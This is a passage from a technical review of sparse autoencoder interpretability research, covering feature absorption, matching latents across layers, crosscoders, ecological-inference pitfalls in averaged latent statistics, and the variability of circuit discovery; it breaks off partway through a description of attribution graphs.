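If the SAE can use two latents per input without a penalty, the loss depends only on the error. The dictionary with a "dog" latent has no error and needs just three latents, so splitting further would not lower the loss. With an L1 penalty, having many latents for each breed gives a lower loss than having a "dog" latent, however small λ is, as long as enough latents are available. Whether the SAE keeps a "dog" latent for the same model therefore depends on the loss used.

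A fixed k prevents absorption of the parent latent only if k is high enough. With k = 1, the "dog" and "labrador" latents can't both fire, so a TopK SAE also learns latents for breeds. In real text, absorption can also free one of the k active latents to represent something else in the passage. Peng and colleagues' theorems assume that every input contains exactly K atoms, which rules out this competition. Real inputs surely differ in how many features they contain, so any fixed k will be too low for some of them.

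The theories also make different assumptions about feature strength. Absorption works by subtracting the child's activation from the parent's. If "dog" has strength 0.4 and "labrador" has strength 0.9, the "dog" latent would be left at −0.5, which is impossible. Peng and colleagues assume that children are sometimes stronger than their parents, which rules out this kind of absorption. In the earlier example of "starts with S" and "short", both features had strength 1, so the subtraction left exactly zero. Both assumptions may be right for different features, since a text can be more or less about dogs, but a word either starts with S or doesn't.

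The two groups' experiments don't contradict each other either. Leask and colleagues used an L1 penalty and kept L0 near 40 as the dictionary grew, and both theories would predict composition under those conditions. Peng and colleagues used TopK and raised k. They also studied embeddings of whole texts, while Leask and colleagues studied activations at single tokens, which carry the information that later layers use to predict the next word. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next place to test their predictions.

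The evidence from tokens is less favourable to their theory so far, since absorption and the sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured both got worse in larger Gemma Scope dictionaries. But those SAEs may have had too few active latents, and Peng and colleagues' results are also compatible with some absorption. The "a" latent in their largest dictionary missed 7% of the "ap" words, and some of those could be exceptions like "short".

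### An experiment to decide

The most useful experiment would be to train L1 and TopK SAEs on the same activations, once on a language model's residual stream and once on text embeddings. Each type would need sizes from about 2,000 to at least 131,000 latents and several seeds at each size, with one series at low L0 and another at high L0. Researchers could then follow known parent features, such as first letters, and measure how many cases of each the best latent misses.

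The most informative series is TopK on tokens with a high, fixed k. If the theory of atoms is right about language models, parents should miss few cases once the dictionary is large enough, and adding latents should not make them miss more. If parents keep losing cases however high k is, the theory is wrong for those activations. In the L1 series, Dorrell's result implies that parents should eventually disappear at any penalty weight, though perhaps only in dictionaries too large to train. If parents disappear with L1 but survive with TopK on the same activations, then whether a dictionary has a "dog" latent depends on the loss, and the absence of one is not evidence about the model.

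Tests of stability across sizes should use a threshold nearer 0.9, so that a latent for "blue square" no longer counts as a match for "blue". Training a meta-SAE on the largest dictionaries would test atomicity more directly. If their latents are atoms, the meta-SAE should explain little more of their variance than it would of the variance of random directions. The Gemini dictionaries already provide a hint of this. The median cosine similarity among their latents for "a" prefixes fell from 0.14 at 32,768 latents to 0.01 at 131,072, but k also doubled between those sizes.

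The experiment also needs a case where the theory should fail, such as a model with random weights or artificial data that isn't a sum of atoms. If latents persist across SAE sizes just as often in that case, persistence comes from the SAEs themselves and isn't evidence that a model has atoms.

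## How findings depend on the layer

Changing the dictionary size changes how an SAE divides up the same activations, but changing the layer changes the activations themselves. An SAE trained at one layer reconstructs distant layers badly, so each layer needs its own dictionary. A comparison of layers therefore always combines a difference in the model's activations with a difference in the dictionary.

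In the notation used earlier, the residual stream after layer 12 is

x₁₂ = x₆ + (a₇ + p₇) + … + (a₁₂ + p₁₂)

A feature in x₆ can persist into x₁₂, so it can have a latent in many dictionaries. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two features that persist through five layers and a third, computed from them, present in the last three. Separate SAEs for each layer would need 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 latents for these three features.

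### Following a latent from layer to layer

Researchers match latents between layers mainly by comparing their decoder directions or their activations on the same text. Comparing directions requires no text, but it misses a feature whose direction changes between layers. Comparing activations can match such a feature, but it can also pair two different features that usually occur together.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared latents' activations over 10 million tokens. They counted a latent as passed through if its correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95, and as having disappeared otherwise. They counted a latent as having appeared if no latent in the previous layer correlated with it that strongly. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*,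 compared decoder directions instead and required a cosine similarity of only 0.3. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) also used decoder directions, in a model of gene activity in single cells.

| Model | Study | Layers compared | Latents without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Balcells and colleagues | Each layer and the next | More than half, rising to 80% in later layers |
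| GPT-2 small | Cho and colleagues | 0 and 1 | 87% |
| | | 1 and 2 | 16% |
| | | Later pairs | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Cho and colleagues | 0 and 1 | 83% |
| | | 1 and 2 | 52% |
| | | Later pairs | Under 5% |
| Single-cell model | *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge* | Each layer and the next | 97–98% |

The GPT-2 rows describe the same public SAEs, which have 24,576 latents at every layer. Between layers 1 and 2, 16% of latents have no match under one matching rule and more than half have none under the other, so a percentage of persistent latents means little unless the matching rule is also given.

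Requiring a cosine similarity of 0.3 is a weak test. Cho and colleagues put that value at three times the average for random pairs, so the average is about 0.1. If unrelated pairs vary around 0.1 as much as random directions do in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the highest similarity among 24,576 pairs would be about 0.25 by chance. Requiring a correlation of 0.95, by contrast, would exclude a latent that has only become somewhat broader or narrower.

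The large break after layer 0 is partly a change of direction. These GPT-2 SAEs take the stream before each layer's blocks as input, so the layer-0 SAE receives only the token and its position. The first blocks then change the stream a great deal. But the activations of a layer-0 latent for panic and anxiety have a correlation of 0.97 with those of a latent at layer 1. Balcells and colleagues followed it up to layer 5, with correlations of at least 0.96 at every step. The automatic labels changed more than the activations did, from "panic and anxiety" to "a sense of urgency or crisis" and back to "panic". Someone comparing only the labels might think the model had turned one concept into another.

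Some of the remaining turnover comes from the dictionaries. The single-cell study kept dictionary size and sparsity the same at every layer, but L0 varies across layers in the GPT-2 and Gemma SAEs. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) reports that matching latents between layers gets harder when more than about 100 are active. The random seed also adds turnover. Training a second SAE on the same layer with a different seed would show how much turnover occurs without any change in the model. Gemma Scope's shared seed may help explain why so few latents in Gemma's later layers lack a match.

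A latent could also seem to disappear because the next layer's SAE has no latent for its feature. Balcells and colleagues looked for such features in that SAE's reconstruction error, along the old decoder direction, and found no sign of them. They concluded that the features had probably disappeared, perhaps by splitting or merging. The test would miss a feature that had moved to another direction, or one that several latents in the next layer reconstruct together.

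### Looking for a latent's origin

Comparing a latent with latents from earlier in the model can suggest where it came from. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) compares a latent in the stream after a layer with latents in the stream before that layer and in the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP blocks. If only the earlier stream has a similar latent, the layer probably passed the feature along. If a block's output also has one, the block probably processed the feature. If only a block's output has one, the feature may be new.

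They applied this to Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents in each dictionary, and checked which of the matched latents were active at the same time. Many latents in layers 0 to 5 had no active predecessor. From about layer 16, a growing share came only from the earlier stream, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP. This suggests that the model forms fewer new features in its later layers, though a feature can also appear new because the previous dictionary lacked a latent for it.

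Intervening gives better evidence than similarity alone. Laptev and colleagues removed a matched predecessor and checked whether the later latent stopped activating. Choosing the most similar predecessor worked much better than choosing at random from the five most similar, at least for predecessors in the earlier stream. This shows that the later latent depends on the earlier one, but not that the two represent the same feature, since the later latent would also stop activating if it were a different feature computed from the earlier one.

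### One dictionary for several layers

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for several layers. Each latent has one activation per token, computed from all the layers together, and a separate decoder direction for each layer:

f = ReLU(Σₗ Wₗxₗ + b)

x̂ₗ = Dₗf + cₗ

Training a crosscoder minimises the reconstruction error summed over layers, plus a penalty on each latent's activation multiplied by the total length of its decoder directions. The crosscoder treats a feature as the same across layers if it is active on the same tokens, even when its direction changes. In the example where separate SAEs needed 13 latents, the ideal crosscoder would need three.

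Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary shared across layers, on all layers of an 18-layer model. For most latents, the decoder vector was longest at one layer and shorter at the layers on either side, often tapering off gradually. The vectors' directions also changed considerably between layers. So there is often no obvious layer at which a feature arises. The gradual growth has at least two possible explanations: several layers may build the feature together, or one layer may produce it and later ones amplify it.

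This kind of crosscoder can also place a feature too early, because its encoder reads later layers. Suppose a model first detects sarcasm at layer 10, and layer 3 represents only the phrase "oh great", which often accompanies sarcasm. Giving the sarcasm latent a decoder direction for "oh great" at layer 3 lowers the average error there, just as hedging does in a small SAE. The sarcasm latent then seems to exist at layer 3. A weakly causal crosscoder prevents this because each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones.

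Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes weakly causal crosscoders for the Gemma 3 models. Each covers four layers (7, 13, 17 and 22 in the 1B model), so a latent that reads from layer 13 could represent a feature that arose anywhere from layer 8 to layer 13. The initialisation also favours early layers, because McDougall and colleagues filled each crosscoder with latents from single-layer SAEs, beginning with the earliest layer and skipping later latents that resembled ones already chosen. Decoder directions stayed fairly close to their initial values during training, so the layer a latent reads from partly reflects how the crosscoder was initialised.

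A latent can have long decoder directions at every layer without depending on every layer. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) set each layer's input to zero in turn and measured how much each latent's activation changed. For each latent, they divided the sum of these changes by the largest. If removing three layers separately changes a latent's activation by 80%, 40% and 40%, and removing any other layer has no effect, the result is 1.6 ÷ 0.8 = 2. For crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight layers of Pythia 410M, the average was about 2 out of a possible 8. The same calculation using the lengths of decoder directions gave more than 7.

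This is good evidence that decoder lengths are a poor guide to which layers a latent reads, but it doesn't show that most features occupy only two layers. If all eight layers carry the same feature, a latent can read it from one layer and reconstruct it in the rest. The proposed fix shares weights between layers and randomly hides some layers during training, which roughly doubled the average number of layers a latent reads. But hiding layers favors latents that read from several, so the higher average may reflect the training rather than the model.

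Lindsey and colleagues describe a more direct method for claims about a single layer. They trained a crosscoder that reads the residual stream before an MLP and reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output. Its latents fell into three clear groups, found only in the stream, only in the output, or in both. Those found only in the output are candidates for features that the MLP computes. One of these responds to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs are latents for particular words of that kind.

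### What changes with depth

Latents in early layers tend to respond to particular words. Cho and colleagues looked for latents that respond to one word and its variants, and found 91% of GPT-2's at layer 0. The residual stream at that point contains only the token and its position, which makes this result less surprising. In the Gemma models, whose SAEs take the residual stream after each layer as input, such latents are spread over layers 0 to 4.

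Gemma Scope 2 allows a fairer comparison of layers. It has residual stream SAEs for every layer of five models, with about 16,000 or 256,000 latents and a target L0 of 10 or 100. Using the same two settings at every layer also keeps the average firing rate fixed. This helps when comparing label scores, because McDougall and colleagues found, at four depths in the 1B model, that latents that fire often have slightly lower scores. Layers with the same average rate can still have different mixtures of common and rare latents, so a comparison of their label scores should match latents by frequency.

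In the single-cell study, SAEs explained less of the variance in deeper layers, even with the same size and sparsity. A concept missing from a deeper layer's dictionary may therefore still be present in that layer's activations, in the part the SAE failed to reconstruct.

The effect of removing a latent also depends on depth. For latents that respond to one word, Cho and colleagues measured how removal changed the model's score for that word. In Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents at every layer, the score fell by an average of 0.020 for removals in the first quarter of layers and 0.262 for removals in the last. Across two models and two types of SAE, early removals caused between 4 and 16 times as much total disruption in later layers as late removals did. Much of that difference may arise because early removals can affect more layers. In a 26-layer model, about 22 layers follow a layer in the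 first quarter, and about three follow one in the last quarter.

Seeds may matter less for causal findings in deeper layers. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched latents between sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds on DINOv2, a vision model, and tested whether removing either latent in a pair had the same effect on the output. The share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

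There may be no single best layer for studying a model's predictions. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) choose a layer for each token by estimating how much the probability of the correct next token would fall if that layer's activation were zero. They train one SAE on the chosen activations, which come from layers 3 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B. With 64 active latents, putting the SAE's reconstructions back into the model lowered the prediction loss by 0.20, while those of a TopK SAE at layer 11 raised it by 0.10.

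Zeng and colleagues think the gain comes from removing parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. But in their main experiments they use the correct next token to help choose the layer, so the choice can leak information about the answer. A choice among nine layers can convey up to ln 9 (about 2.2) of information, in the same units as the loss, so a small leak could explain a gain of 0.20.

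Layer choice can also confound comparisons of methods. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for controlling the language in which Llama 3.1 8B replies. A direction computed from raw activations scored 84.5 and one computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. But the first used layer 20 and the second used layer 25, so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

### A latent at layer 12 but not at layer 6

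Suppose an analyst finds a sarcasm latent at layer 12, active on the last word of "Oh great, another delay" but not of "Oh no, another delay". The SAE at layer 6 has the same size and L0 but no such latent. Four explanations are possible, and a linear probe for sarcasm at layer 6 divides them into two pairs:

| Explanation | Linear probe at layer 6 | Result that separates it from the other in its pair |
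|---|---|---|
| The model computes sarcasm between the layers | Fails | Copying the layer-6 vector at "delay" into the plain sentence leaves the layer-12 latent off |
| Layer 6 represents sarcasm, but not linearly | Fails | The same copy turns the layer-12 latent on |
| The layer-6 dictionary is too small | Succeeds | The probe direction is mostly in the SAE's error, and a larger dictionary has a sarcasm latent |
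| Absorption hid the latent | Succeeds | Narrower latents contain the probe direction, and a smaller or less sparse dictionary has a general one |

The probe's training examples need to include sincere uses of "great", or the probe may learn to detect only that word. If the probe succeeds, the analyst should remove its direction at layer 6 and check whether the layer-12 latent weakens. If nothing changes, the probe may have found something that the model doesn't use to detect sarcasm.

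To separate the two dictionary problems, let u be the probe direction and e the SAE's error at layer 6. Then

u · x₆ = u · c + Σᵢ fᵢ(u · dᵢ) + u · e

The analyst can compare each term between sarcastic and plain sentences. If the difference is mostly in u · e, the dictionary has no latent for sarcasm. If the difference comes from latents for phrases such as "oh great" and "yeah, right", those latents have absorbed sarcasm. A difference spread over a few broad latents would suggest hedging, another sign that the dictionary is too small.

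When the linear probe fails, the copying test works because the sentences differ only in an earlier word. If the vector at "delay" already contains everything needed, the later layers can detect sarcasm from it even when it is copied into the plain sentence. If it doesn't, attention must bring in the missing information after layer 6. A small nonlinear probe is less decisive because it can compute sarcasm from pieces of information that the model has not yet combined. The copying test has a similar weakness when all the pieces are already in one vector. "Not yet computed" and "present but not linear" then predict the same result, and the difference between them is partly a matter of definition.

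If the probe fails, the analyst can also see which layers contribute to the layer-12 latent. The latent's encoder takes the dot product of x₁₂ with a fixed direction w. Since x₁₂ is x₆ plus the outputs of the later blocks, w · x₁₂ splits into a part from x₆ and a part from each of those blocks. Suppose w · x₁₂ is 12 higher for the sarcastic sentence, with 1 from x₆, 9 from the attention block at layer 10 and 2 from the other blocks. Layer 10 then wrote most of what the latent detects. This alone would not show that layer 10 computed it, since a block can also copy a feature from another token or move it to a new direction.

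Gemma Scope 2 includes the dictionaries for much of this. An analyst could compare SAEs at layers 6 and 12 with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 100, then look for the missing latent in a layer-6 SAE with 256,000 latents. The layer-6 SAE may also lack a sarcasm latent because of its random seed. Checking this would require training more SAEs, because the suite has extra seeds at only four depths in each model, and layer 6 is never one of them.

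## Averages over inputs and ecological inference

Researchers usually report a latent's activations and effects as averages over many tokens or prompts. An average can be accurate for a set of prompts even when it doesn't describe most of the prompts in the set. Social scientists face the same problem in ecological inference, where they try to learn about individuals from totals for the areas they live in.

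### Literacy in the 1930 census

Sociologists once routinely used correlations between areas as a substitute for correlations between people. In 1950, Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, compared the two using US census data on people aged 10 and over:

| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
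| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

About 16% of Black people were illiterate, compared with 3% of white people. The individual correlation is weak because most people in both groups could read. For birthplace, the individual and regional correlations have opposite signs. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the country, yet regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy. This is probably because immigrants had mostly settled where the native-born population was more literate.

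The difference between states and regions is a scale effect. Reading either of those columns as if it described individuals would be the ecological fallacy. Robinson gives an equation that connects them, which rearranges to

r = η₁η₂r_A + √(1 − η₁²)√(1 − η₂²)r_W

Here r is the correlation between individuals, r_A the correlation between areas (weighted by population), and r_W the average correlation within areas. The numbers η₁ and η₂ measure how much each property differs between areas, from 0 if every area has the same average to 1 if everyone within an area is alike. If both are 0.3, then r = 0.09r_A + 0.91r_W, so even an r_A of 0.95 adds less than 0.09 to r.

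Area totals don't determine r_W. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents of all races. Of the Black residents, 4,000 were illiterate, but both totals could have been the same if all or none of them had been.

### Bounds, regression and King's method

Suppose a group makes up a share X of an area's people, and a share Y of all the people there have some outcome. If b is the outcome's rate inside the group and w its rate outside, then

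Y = bX + w(1 − X)

The totals give X and Y, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. Duncan and Davis pointed out in 1953 that b and w must each lie between 0 and 1, so

max(0, (X + Y − 1)/X) ≤ b ≤ min(1, Y/X)

These bounds need no assumption except that the totals are correct, but they are often too wide to be useful.

Goodman's regression gives a single estimate instead. It fits a straight line to Y against X across many areas, then reads off the value at X = 1 for the group and at X = 0 for everyone else. This works only if b and w do not vary systematically with X.

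Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, give an example in which they do:

| | Polling station 1 | Polling station 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men as a share of the electorate | 20% | 60% |
| Overall turnout | 70% | 40% |
| Turnout among men | 75% | 50% |
| Turnout among women | 69% | 25% |

A line through the overall figures gives an estimated turnout of 10% for men and 85% for women, although men were more likely to vote at both stations. The estimates are wrong because turnout among both sexes was lower where there were more men. The bounds for men are 0% to 100% at the first station and 0% to 67% at the second. They contain the true values, but they also contain the line's estimate of 10%.

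Totals can show that b and w are not exactly constant, because if they were, every area would fall on the line, as King (1996) notes in *Why context should not count*. The regression can still work if the variation is unrelated to X, but totals cannot show whether it is. As Gnaldi and colleagues explain, the errors around a fitted line are always uncorrelated with X, even when the line is badly wrong.

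King's 1997 method treats each area's b and w as a draw from a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0 and 1. It keeps each area's estimates within the Duncan–Davis bounds, which often makes them more accurate. However, *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) shows that the basic version needs the same assumption as Goodman's regression, because it draws b and w independently of X.

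Kuriwaki and McCartan recommend treating the problem like causal inference from observational data and controlling for variables such as income or distance from a city, so that b and w need to be unrelated to X only among otherwise similar areas. They tested this on 5.1 million registered voters in North Carolina, where public records give each person's race and party. In those records, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method estimated a gap of 72 points, and a newer method with controls reduced the error by only 6 points. Black voters were more often Democrats in heavily Black precincts, which have the most influence on the estimate for an all-Black precinct.

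In part of a Wisconsin congressional district, a simple regression implied that 102% of Trump voters had backed the Republican candidate for the House of Representatives. It also estimated that 9% of Biden voters had backed that candidate, when ballot records showed 16%. An analyst without those records would have seen that 102% was impossible, but 9% would have looked reasonable.

### A latent and a behaviour

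The bounds apply to SAEs if X is the share of prompts on which a latent fires and Y is the share on which the model shows some behaviour. Suppose the latent fires on 80% of prompts and the behaviour occurs on 90%. The two then coincide on between 70% and 80% of prompts, so the behaviour occurs on between 87.5% and 100% of the prompts where the latent fires. If the figures are 30% and 40%, the bounds are 0% and 100%.

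Even the narrow bounds don't show whether the latent and the behaviour are related. With 80% and 90%, all of these are possible:

| Behaviour when the latent fires | Behaviour when it doesn't | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 100% | −0.17 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.67 |

Breaking averages down by topic can show more about how often a latent and a behaviour occur together. Suppose the latent fires on 30% of prompts and the behaviour occurs on 40%, with half the prompts about medicine and half about sport. On the medical prompts, the latent fires 60% of the time and the behaviour occurs 80% of the time. Neither occurs on the sport prompts. The behaviour must then occur on at least two-thirds of the prompts where the latent fires.

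Comparing averages across sets of prompts is riskier. If a latent fires on 20% of prompts in one set and 60% in another, while refusals fall from 70% to 40%, the latent seems to be associated with fewer refusals. The polling station example had the same numbers, and the relationship within each group was the opposite.

SAE researchers rarely need to infer this, because they can count the prompts on which the latent fired, the behaviour occurred, or both. Problems arise when a report gives only averages, especially if a reader takes a latent's firing rate from one table and a behaviour's frequency from another. Reporting the number of prompts on which both occurred would solve the problem. King recommends statistics that don't depend on how the areas are drawn, and this count fits because its total is the same however the prompts are grouped.

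### From tokens to documents and decades

An analyst who pools tokens into documents must choose whether to weight each document or each token equally. Suppose a latent has activation 5 on every token of a 10-token message and never fires in a 990-token message. Averaging the two message means gives 2.5, but averaging over all the tokens gives 0.05. King describes the same choice in US House elections, where a party's average share across districts differs from its share of all votes cast. Both are valid, but the first describes the typical district and the second the typical voter. An analyst studying what users write about probably wants the average over messages, while one studying where the model's computation goes may want the average over tokens.

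Using the maximum activation in each document makes the result depend on document length. A latent that fires on one token in 1,000, regardless of topic, will fire at least once in about 10% of 100-token documents and 99% of 5,000-token documents. Someone comparing customer complaints with product reviews could therefore find an "anger" latent in more of the complaints only because the complaints are longer.

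In *CHRONOLENS*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) studied political texts in five languages, mostly parliamentary records, from 1803 to 2026. They trained crosscoders that share latents across languages or periods instead of across layers. For each language and decade, they averaged each latent's activation over all sentences, then measured how far these averages had moved from the first decade's. They found that two languages could move similar distances in different directions, so they report both.

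An average over sentences doesn't show how activation is distributed across them. A latent that fires on 10% of sentences with activation 10 has the same mean as one that fires on 50% with activation 2. If a latent changed from the first pattern to the second over a century, its average would stay the same. Averages also don't show which latents occur together. If two latents each go from firing on 10% of sentences to 30%, they may still never fire on the same sentence. Bhatia and colleagues check that the direction of change stays similar when they resample the sentences, which shows that the average is reliable, but not that it describes a typical sentence.

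### Judging a latent by its strongest examples

People who label latents often look at the strongest activations instead of an average, which can mislead them in a different way. Suppose a latent fires on 10,000 tokens. Its activation is above 8 on 500 of them, all from legal contracts, and lower on the other 9,500, which come from many kinds of formal writing. The 40 strongest examples will all come from contracts, so the label will probably be "legal contracts", which is wrong for 95% of the tokens. A random sample of 40 of these tokens would include about two from contracts.

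Testing a label against random text does not catch this mistake. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) labelled the signals that attention heads receive from earlier parts of a model. These signals are not SAE latents, but the labelling procedure is the same. One language model wrote each label from the contexts where the signal was strongest, and another judged whether the label fitted those contexts better than random ones. The share of labels that passed was 63% in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The "legal contracts" label would pass this test easily, because few random contexts come from contracts and the test leaves out weaker activations.

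### Averaging the effect of an intervention

A latent's strongest examples also don't show how it affects the model's output. To find out, researchers change the latent and measure the effect, usually as an average over prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) examines the individual effects behind such averages, using a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis.

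The test uses up to 64 prompts on which a latent is active. For each prompt, running the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without that latent gives a vector of changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. C is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors. If C is close to 1, removing the latent changes the scores in nearly the same proportions on every prompt.

C also determines how much of the effect survives averaging. The average of n such vectors has a squared length of

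C + (1 − C)/n

With 64 prompts, the average vector is about a third as long as the individual vectors when C = 0.1, and an eighth as long when C = 0.

Hoang and colleagues applied this to three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, all on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One group of latents was active on nearly all prompts in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the text or translating one. The other group came from a procedure that selects latents for changing the country the model assigns to a city.

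| Latents | Number analysed | One shared direction | Other structure in a few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and similar tasks, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 |
| Countries, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Countries, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Countries, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |

The 239 include some latents more than once, because the researchers counted them separately for each task.

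The copying latents still matter to the model. On a task that requires matching words to labels in the prompt, zeroing nine of them in the TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Zeroing nine other latents that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The copying latents' effects point in different directions because each prompt has a different right answer. Suppose removing a copying latent lowers the correct word's score by 5 on each of 100 prompts, all with different answers, and changes nothing else. Averaged over all the prompts, the score of any one of those answers changes by only −0.05, which looks like no effect, while the score of whichever word is correct changes by −5. Whether averaging hides the effect therefore depends on which outcomes the analyst groups together.

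The finding that few latents have one consistent effect is fairly convincing for these tasks, but the exact proportions are less so. The procedure for countries selected 12,900 latents in the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary, and many of them probably have little to do with countries. In the TopK SAE it selected 1,167, of which 14 (1.2%) had a single direction. The method also assigned no pattern to most of the copying latents and most of the ReLU latents for countries, so their effects could have structure that it missed.

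An average can also be near zero when an effect is positive on some prompts and negative on others. Hoang and colleagues looked for latents whose effects lie along a single line but point in opposite directions. They found 14 among the latents for countries and none among the copying latents, so such complete reversals seem rare.

### Circuits from many prompts and from one

The most direct comparisons between single prompts and averages come from research on circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and the connections between them that reproduces the model's behaviour on some task. The components are usually attention heads and MLPs, not latents. Common methods score each connection on every prompt, average the scores, and keep the connections with the largest averages.

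*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tests what happens when the prompts need different mechanisms. It mixes addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and looks for one circuit for both in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit's faithfulness is 1 if it performs as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every connection disabled.

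| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on additions | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Additions | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts mostly combines the two separate circuits. Of its connections, 98% appear in at least one of them, and only 28% appear in both. It does well on both tasks, so an analyst who saw only its scores might wrongly conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both.

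This can happen within a single task too. Rai and colleagues made different versions of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure, and compared 136 pairs of versions. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. These figures may overstate the differences, because the researchers accounted for chance variation in the test prompts but not for variation between repeated searches for a circuit.

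Circuits for single prompts also fall into groups. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 small must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The circuits formed two groups according to the sentence template, with considerable overlap within each group and almost none between them. Franco and colleagues used unfinished sentences about two people, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed something to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2 the circuits depended on the order of the names, and in Pythia 160M they depended on smaller differences in wording.

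However, circuits with different connections can still share a mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but each worked about as well on the other's prompts as on its own. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits.

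The choice of settings adds further variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports 330 circuit searches for one task in GPT-2 small, run with varying settings. Of 32,491 possible connections, 464 were selected at least once, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

Testing a circuit on other prompts therefore gives better evidence than comparing lists of connections. Rai and colleagues found that the median overlap was only slightly higher for pairs in which both circuits worked on the other version (0.54) than for pairs in which neither did (0.45), on a scale where 1 means identical circuits. Similarly, if two prompts activate different latents, the analyst still needs to check whether changing those latents has different effects.

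Scores for single prompts can mislead too. Wu and colleagues found that a circuit with a good average could score extremely badly on some prompts, but they argue that these bad scores are mostly harmless. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the whole model's effect, so it can be far from 1 when the model's effect is small. If the model raises the probability of the right verb by 0.02 and the circuit raises it by 0.06, the circuit's faithfulness is 3, even though the two effects differ by only 0.04.

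### From one case to the whole dataset

The reverse error is to assume that what holds for individual cases also holds for the whole dataset. In Robinson's figures, immigrants were more often illiterate than other people, but illiteracy was not higher in states with more immigrants.

Interpretability researchers make this error when they trace one prompt and describe the result as how the model does the task. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Qwen2.5 7B using prompts that asked about the first object in a list. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object, a drop that tests using only first-object prompts would have missed.

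Testing more prompts helps only if they represent the whole dataset. If an intervention works on 10 out of 10 randomly chosen prompts, it could still fail on as many as 26% of the dataset, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% at the same confidence takes about 300 randomly chosen prompts with no failures. These figures don't apply to the 10 prompts on which a latent fires most strongly, because an intervention that works on all of those may do nothing where the latent is only weakly active.

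## Grouping latents into larger units

Feature splitting makes it harder to say what causes a behaviour. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes with the word "during", and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Latents in larger dictionaries tended to be less general. An explanation of why the model writes "during" would therefore involve different latents for different prompts and different dictionary sizes.

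A smaller dictionary might have more general latents, but it would capture less of what the model computes. Researchers who trace causes therefore often train a large dictionary and merge its latents afterwards, whereas subspace-aware SAEs form groups during training. Merging latents is closer to the geographers' problem than changing the dictionary size is, because each latent belongs to one group, just as each Iowa county belongs to one zone. The analyst again chooses how many groups to make and what goes in each.

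### From latents to an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which latents contributed to an output on one prompt and how they affected each other. Ameisen and colleagues build theirs from a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Making a graph takes five steps:

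1. Run the model on the prompt and record which latents are active at each token.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, add its reconstruction errors back in, and hold fixed the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations. The output is then exactly the original one, and each latent's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
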